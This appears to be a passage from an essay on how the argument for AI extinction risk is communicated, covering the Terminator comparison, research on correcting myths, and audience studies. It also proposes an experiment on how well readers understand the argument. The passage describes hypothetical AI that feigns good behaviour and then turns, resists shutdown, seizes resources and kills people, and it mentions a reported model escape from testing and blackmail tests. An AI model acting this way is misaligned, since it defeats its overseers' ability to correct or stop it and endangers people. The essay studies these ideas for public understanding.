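Some explainers deny the malice framing outright. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* criticizes articles that show an evil-looking robot with a weapon for wrongly suggesting that the worry is about consciousness, evil and robots. It calls machines turning evil a "red herring" and says the real worry is competence. It also answers the claim that machines can't have goals by pointing out that this thought wouldn't comfort someone being chased by a heat-seeking missile. The missile example conveys step 1 without involving feelings, but people build missiles to kill, so it may also make readers think of misuse.

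The word "competence" covers only step 5. The institute also mentions misaligned goals and the ants, but a reader who remembers only the slogan has to guess what the machine would be competent at. The blog post *Myths About the Risks of AI* repeats that evil AI is a red herring and competence is the real worry, but three sentences later it warns that an AI could be "highly competent in achieving malevolent goals".

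AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, has softened its denial that the concern is about malice. An earlier page, *Is AI safety about systems becoming malevolent or conscious?*, said that concern about misaligned AI was not based on worries that AI would "turn evil". The current page, *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, still says that the concern isn't based on revenge or hatred, but it acknowledges "some vague similarities" to fiction. It says AI could quickly become much more intelligent, act more independently and learn more about its own situation. AI could also behave well for strategic reasons and then suddenly "take the mask off". The page calls malevolence "less central than indifference" and predicts that if an AI killed people, its reasons would be "just business".

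The newer wording, "less central", is safer than a flat denial because it leaves room for some hostility. Fine-tuned models have produced hostile answers that served no further purpose, and Christiano has suggested that AI might dislike people somewhat. A reader who has seen one of those answers could easily take a flat denial for ignorance or spin.

Denials also work better for some audiences than for others. UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths* addresses people who aren't worried enough, and the first myth it disputes is that human-level AI is just science fiction. Someone who believes that myth may hear "it isn't about evil robots" as confirmation that there is nothing to fear.

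### Whether the risk is like *The Terminator*

The best case against denial is skluug's (2022) blog post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, which skluug reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It starts with a 2021 podcast in which the host, Matt Yglesias, asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and mocked stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity".

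But Skynet doesn't loathe anyone. As skluug points out, a character in the first film says it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet fights back. The harm is instrumental, and the reasoning is close to the coffee robot's. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* likewise turns on its crew because their plan to disconnect it would endanger the mission. Piper's description better fits the speech in *The Matrix* that compares humanity to a plague.

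According to skluug, when people deny the resemblance and then describe machines exterminating humanity, listeners wonder whether they have misunderstood or someone is hiding something. skluug thinks people really deny it because they fear sounding silly. skluug also argues that fiction can help a cause, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* coincided with growing political support for asteroid defence. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this with other risks.

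Trying to avoid the Terminator comparison can also distort the argument. skluug describes a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." The journalist took Christiano's account of AI systems seeking "influence" to be about persuading people, which made the danger sound gentler than Christiano had. Christiano replied that he meant influence over resources in general, with controlling the military as "a central example".

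The replies are mostly about the rest of the film. *Followup on Terminator*, in which skluug collects them, quotes several objections:

- One commenter, Gavin, said the films place the danger in androids, when it comes from intelligence itself.
- Others objected that the films are about people winning physical fights against robots, whereas people would lose to a superintelligence almost at once.
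- Mauricio argued that busy engineers and policy staff decide quickly whether an idea deserves attention, and may assume that the speaker got it from a film.

skluug accepted much of this. The follow-up calls the failure to deal with killer robots the most glaring hole in the original post, and withdraws the charge that denying the resemblance is "fundamentally dishonest". On the other side, Aryeh Englander reported that the comparison had rarely made the risk less plausible to the people he spoke to, and had often made it feel more real. He also admitted to having repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet before he saw *Terminator 2*.

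That admission points to a weakness on both sides. skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but a comparison depends on what listeners remember, and many will remember a metal skeleton with red eyes. CNN's phrase "Skynet-like evil" suggests that reporters do too. Piper's preferred comparison, the cigarette company Philip Morris, has the opposite fault, since it conveys harm for profit but no machine that resists control. When someone asks about the film, the most accurate answer is probably that it is right about why Skynet attacks, which is that people try to switch it off, but not about the robot war.

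In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) has a more basic objection to talking about rogue machines. He argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and then mistakenly dismiss the whole danger. He thinks the fundamental problem is that superintelligence will confer raw power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. This argument may persuade more people, but it moves the discussion from indifference towards misuse.

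### Research on negation and correction

Commenters in the Terminator dispute noticed that nobody had tested their assumptions. Psychologists have studied denials and corrections on other topics, and their results suggest where saying "AI isn't evil" might fail.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) studied how people remember negated descriptions. If the denied trait has a familiar opposite, people tend to remember the opposite, so "not tidy" becomes "messy". If it has none, as with "not charismatic", they are more likely to remember the denied trait and forget the "not". Either result would be bad for the indifference argument. "Not evil" has a familiar opposite, "good", and a listener who remembers that AI is good has forgotten that it could be dangerous even without malice. Indifference is a third possibility, so an explainer has to state it explicitly.

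In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read reports about a warehouse fire, including one that said a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders. Many kept using these to explain the fire even after a later report said the closet had been empty. They did so much less when the correction also gave another cause, such as evidence of arson. If the same holds for AI, saying "it isn't hatred" removes the listener's explanation for the killing, and the correction also needs steps 3 and 4 to replace it.

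Researchers once feared that repeating a myth to deny it would strengthen it. Skurnik and colleagues (2005) found that older adults who had repeatedly heard that a health claim was false were more likely, three days later, to remember it as true. Later work was mostly reassuring. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found no reliable sign that corrections backfired. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, concludes that such effects are rare and shouldn't deter anyone from correcting a widespread myth.

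The handbook advises stating the fact first, mentioning the myth once, explaining why it is wrong, and ending by repeating the fact. It also warns against spreading a myth that few people have heard, but the myth of evil robots is already widely known. Later experiments found that the order of these parts makes little difference, so including the explanation matters more than where it goes. An account of AI risk that followed the handbook's order would start with "an AI could kill people because its goals give them no weight" and then deny that the AI hates them.

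### A sample explanation

The passage below follows that advice and includes all five steps.

> AI companies are trying to build systems that finish long projects by working around obstacles. Training shapes such a system's goals, but its makers can't reliably control or check them. The system could therefore end up with goals in which people don't matter, just as ants don't matter in a dam builder's plans. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and harder to reach once someone switches the system off. People use those resources and control the switch, so they are in the way. If the system were far more capable than we are, it could take the resources people live on and deliberately kill anyone likely to stop it, without hating them.

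- **Step 1** is the first sentence. It describes what the system does and avoids "want", which readers may take for a feeling. It also avoids claiming that every superintelligence must have goals, because companies are building goal-directed systems on purpose.
- **Step 2** is the second sentence. By blaming training, it keeps readers from concluding, as they might from King Midas, that a better prompt would be enough.
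- **Step 3** is the third sentence, where "could" matters because a wrong goal might still include some concern for people. The ants appear here, at the step they illustrate best.
- **Step 4** takes two sentences, since reporters and reviewers lost this step more often than any other. The off-switch comes from the coffee robot, without the word "dead".
- **Step 5** is the last sentence. Its "if" shows sceptics like Caplan exactly which claim they dispute. The sentence covers both side-effect and instrumental harm, and it mentions hatred only after the reader has another reason for the killing.

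## What experiments show about explaining the argument

Nobody has tested that sample explanation on readers. Researchers and campaigners have tested many other texts about AI risk, but they have mostly measured whether people become more worried or more willing to act. A few have measured whether people remember what they read. To judge an explanation of the indifference argument, they would also have to measure whether people can restate why an AI would do harm without wishing anyone ill. Someone who hears Hawking's ant analogy might raise their estimate of the danger and remember the ants a week later, yet still believe that the AI would despise us.

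Comprehension is easy to overlook. Yanni, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked who was testing public messages about AI safety and listed five outcomes worth measuring, but didn't include whether people understand a message. The five were whether people remember, notice, like and act on a message, and what they associate with it.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised objections. One was that language models might understand human goals better because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

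*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how opinions changed among 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended, who answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median moved from 40–60% to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

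| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Only two people account for the fall among self-described experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections.

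The audience was unusual because it had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Its median estimate before the talk was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. No comparison group heard a different talk, so some of the rise could have come from listeners wanting to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study.

People also became more confident in their estimates. Confidence rose by 0.3 on a five-point scale for the whole group, and by 0.8 for those who had known only a little about the topic. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. But they never asked participants why an AI would kill anyone, so a newcomer who became certain that machines will come to hate us would look like a success in their data.

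### Experts who don't know "instrumental convergence"

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field asked how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the name for step 4. Of all respondents, 63% (and 70% of the academics) said they had never heard of it or had only heard of it, while 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

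Reporters and reviewers failed to convey step 4 more often than any other step, and these figures suggest that many of the experts they might consult couldn't explain it either. But some experts may know the idea without knowing its name. Of Field's respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. Their agreement doesn't show that they understood step 4, because someone who imagines a machine waking up and wanting to live would also agree.

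Some of the experts were thinking of malicious AI. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one described AI that becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another wrote that the most pressing risk was evil corporations, not "evil AI destroying humanity". Both rejected the idea of malicious AI without mentioning AI that is indifferent to humans.

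Field also tested whether reading changes experts' minds. Respondents rated nine statements about AI risk, read one randomly assigned text, and rated the statements again. The texts were an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-future scenario, and a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no text had a statistically significant effect on their views. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

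Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so the survey may overstate how much experts in general know about AI safety.

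### Messages that move people to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would best motivate them to sign a petition or do something similar. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 different sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

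This method ranks messages against each other, so a low score doesn't mean a message has no effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe, but people remained much more concerned about immediate harms. Together, the two studies suggest that a warning about extinction can worry people without making extinction risk the cause they would sign a petition for.

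A British trial had a similar result. According to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about AI harms in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. On the index of willingness, environmental harms scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

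Anger usually needs a culprit, and people fit that role better than an indifferent machine does. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports that only one of the messages it tested appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Green Party and the right-wing Reform UK. That message presented AI regulation as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* gives the sample as 2,911 British adults and five focus groups.

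A campaign that wants to make people angry could blame the companies, which is compatible with steps 1 and 2, or it could portray the machine as malicious. None of these tests shows a campaign doing the second. But if portraying the machine as malicious turned out to mobilize more people, a researcher who measured only willingness to act would recommend it.

### Human-like wording and a real incident

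Readers who imagine a hateful machine are imagining a human-like one, but describing AI in less human terms may not change their minds. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human-like descriptions affect readers' opinions. The researchers edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. One said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 people who read these articles changed their views by about the same amount with either version.

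Another 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including Anthropic's report on the blackmail tests. They became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

Hou and colleagues also tested recall with nine factual questions about the articles, and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. Of the 100 people who read about catastrophe, 97 passed. One question asked how an AI might seek power according to the text, and the correct answer was by hacking systems, gaining resources, influencing politics and controlling infrastructure. A reader who thought that AI craves power would choose the same answer as one who understood step 4.

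Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after reading. Those who had read about catastrophe described the chatbot in more human-like terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor was only about 2.7, meaning the data were 2.7 times as likely if the reading had an effect as if it had none. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a factor of 2.9 weak. The result is still worth following up, because warnings may make AI seem more human-like to readers.

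A real incident may have a similar effect. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that rated messages with a dial in July and August. The July script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from testing that summer. This made catastrophic risks plausible to people who had dismissed them as conjecture.

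The story also reminded participants of *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which machines turn on people. Engagious had also changed the August script to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so either change could have brought the films to mind. The published summary doesn't report what participants thought the model was trying to do.

In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that campaigners can win support for regulation without explaining the argument. But one of the policies was a "kill switch" for turning AI off in a crisis, which looks like a complete solution to anyone who has missed step 4. A capable system would have a reason to stop people from using the switch.

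### Earlier experiments

Tests from before 2025 also concentrated on persuasion. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of a poll of Americans that its writer calls "small and scrappy". When people saw counterarguments alongside the arguments for AI risk, they lowered their estimates of the danger more often than they raised them. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%. Results also varied with whether people answered using a text box, a slider or buttons, so the questionnaire's design could easily account for an effect this small.

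Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, tested news articles and videos warning about AI on 500 American and Dutch people. According to *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Everyone saw a warning, so the study has no comparison group. Georgiadis also counted people as more aware if they added AI to a list of possible causes of extinction or moved it higher. Some of the videos featured Hawking and Musk, but neither measure could show whether viewers had taken in any of the reasons for concern.

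In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 students one of four versions of an article about software that recognizes emotions. The "social progress" version promised better healthcare. The "Pandora's box" version warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed and that employers might reprimand bored staff. A third version contained both sets of claims, and a fourth contained neither. The wording had no detectable effect on students' fears or opinions. Students who read both sets of claims had stronger positive emotions, but this was the only significant effect among many outcomes and could be chance.

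Obozintsev also asked the students what they thought of when they heard about AI, and most described a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. One wrote "Robot monsters". The article described dangers from insurers and employers, so the students must have got the idea of dangerous robots elsewhere. Another student feared that systems that "do not perform how we hope" might be too intelligent for people to shut down. That answer includes much of steps 2 and 5 without attributing ill will to the systems.

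### Polls with open answers

Pollsters have since asked open-ended questions about extinction, but not about an AI's reasons for causing it. In *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, far fewer than named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) or pandemics (37%).

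Awareness appears to have grown quickly since then, at least in the United States. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI in answer to a similar question rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The group surveyed 300 people through an online panel and considers the trend more meaningful than the 34% figure. It counts "robots" as a mention of AI, so its measure doesn't distinguish people who are thinking of the Terminator from people who know all five steps of the argument.

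Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons people gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 26% of the public had disagreed with the statement, and 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more. Pollsters could sort answers to "Why would an AI kill people?" in the same way.

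### An experiment on comprehension

No published study appears to have compared warnings that describe AI as malicious with warnings that describe it as indifferent, or to have scored how well people restate the argument. Researchers could do both with four short texts. All four would contain the same prediction, that a powerful AI will take the resources people live on and kill anyone likely to stop it, but each would contain a different explanation of why.

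| Version | Reason given for the harm |
|---|---|
| Full explanation | All five steps, as in the sample explanation |
| Denial | None, except that the AI wouldn't hate anyone |
| Malice | The AI resents taking orders and wants revenge |
| Bare warning | None |

Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one text. They would measure persuasion by asking how likely the disaster is, recall with a short factual quiz a week later, and comprehension by removing the text and asking, "In your own words, why would the AI do this?" Some people will repeat phrases they don't understand, so researchers should also describe a new case, such as an AI that only proves theorems, and ask whether it would have any reason to stop people from switching it off. A reader who understands step 4 should answer yes and be able to explain why.

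Two coders who don't know which text a person read would give one point for each step. The answers below are invented.

| Step | Earns the point | Doesn't earn it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It keeps working towards some result" | "It becomes conscious" |
| 2 | "Training might give it a goal nobody intended" | "Someone types the wrong command" |
| 3 | "People don't count in its goal" | "It looks down on us" |
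| 4 | "It needs our electricity, and we might switch it off" | "It loves being in charge" |
| 5 | "We wouldn't be able to stop it" | "Computers are fast" |

The coders would record the motive separately, using the categories proposed earlier for news articles. They shouldn't count "on purpose" as ill will, because people tend to say this even of an agent that is indifferent to the harm it causes (the side-effect effect).

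Suppose that 20% of people who read the bare warning attribute ill will to the AI, compared with 10% of those who read the full explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196 people,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Hou and colleagues excluded about 9% of their responses, so researchers should recruit about 220 people per group, or 880 in all. If the shares were 10% and 5%, each group would need about 430 people before exclusions.

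Recruiting 880 participants would cost only about $7,200. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* budgets $13,175 to recruit about 1,600, or roughly $8 each. Written answers and the later quiz would add to the cost. Experts are harder to recruit. At Field's response rate, researchers would have to email about 3,900 of them to compare just two of the texts.

A retelling stage would show how the argument changes as it spreads. Each written answer would go to a new reader, who would see nothing else and would explain the danger to a third. The coders would score all three answers and calculate how often indifference became malice at each retelling. Answers in the same chain depend on each other, so researchers should treat the chain as the unit of analysis. With 880 chains of three readers, recruitment would cost about $22,000.

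Even careful retellers could lose much of the argument. If each step has a 90% chance of being kept in each retelling, it has a 73% chance of lasting through three (0.9³). If the steps are kept or lost independently, all five will remain only about 21% of the time (0.73⁵). The experiment would show whether people replace the missing steps with the idea that AI hates us or leave them out.

The comparison between the denial and the full explanation would be the most useful to journalists. If both kept ill will out of people's answers equally well, a reporter with room for one sentence could write that the AI wouldn't hate anyone. If only the full explanation did, the reporter would need room for steps 3 and 4. Campaigners would learn more from the malice text. If it frightened people more than the full explanation did, they would have to choose between spreading alarm and helping people understand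 the warning.
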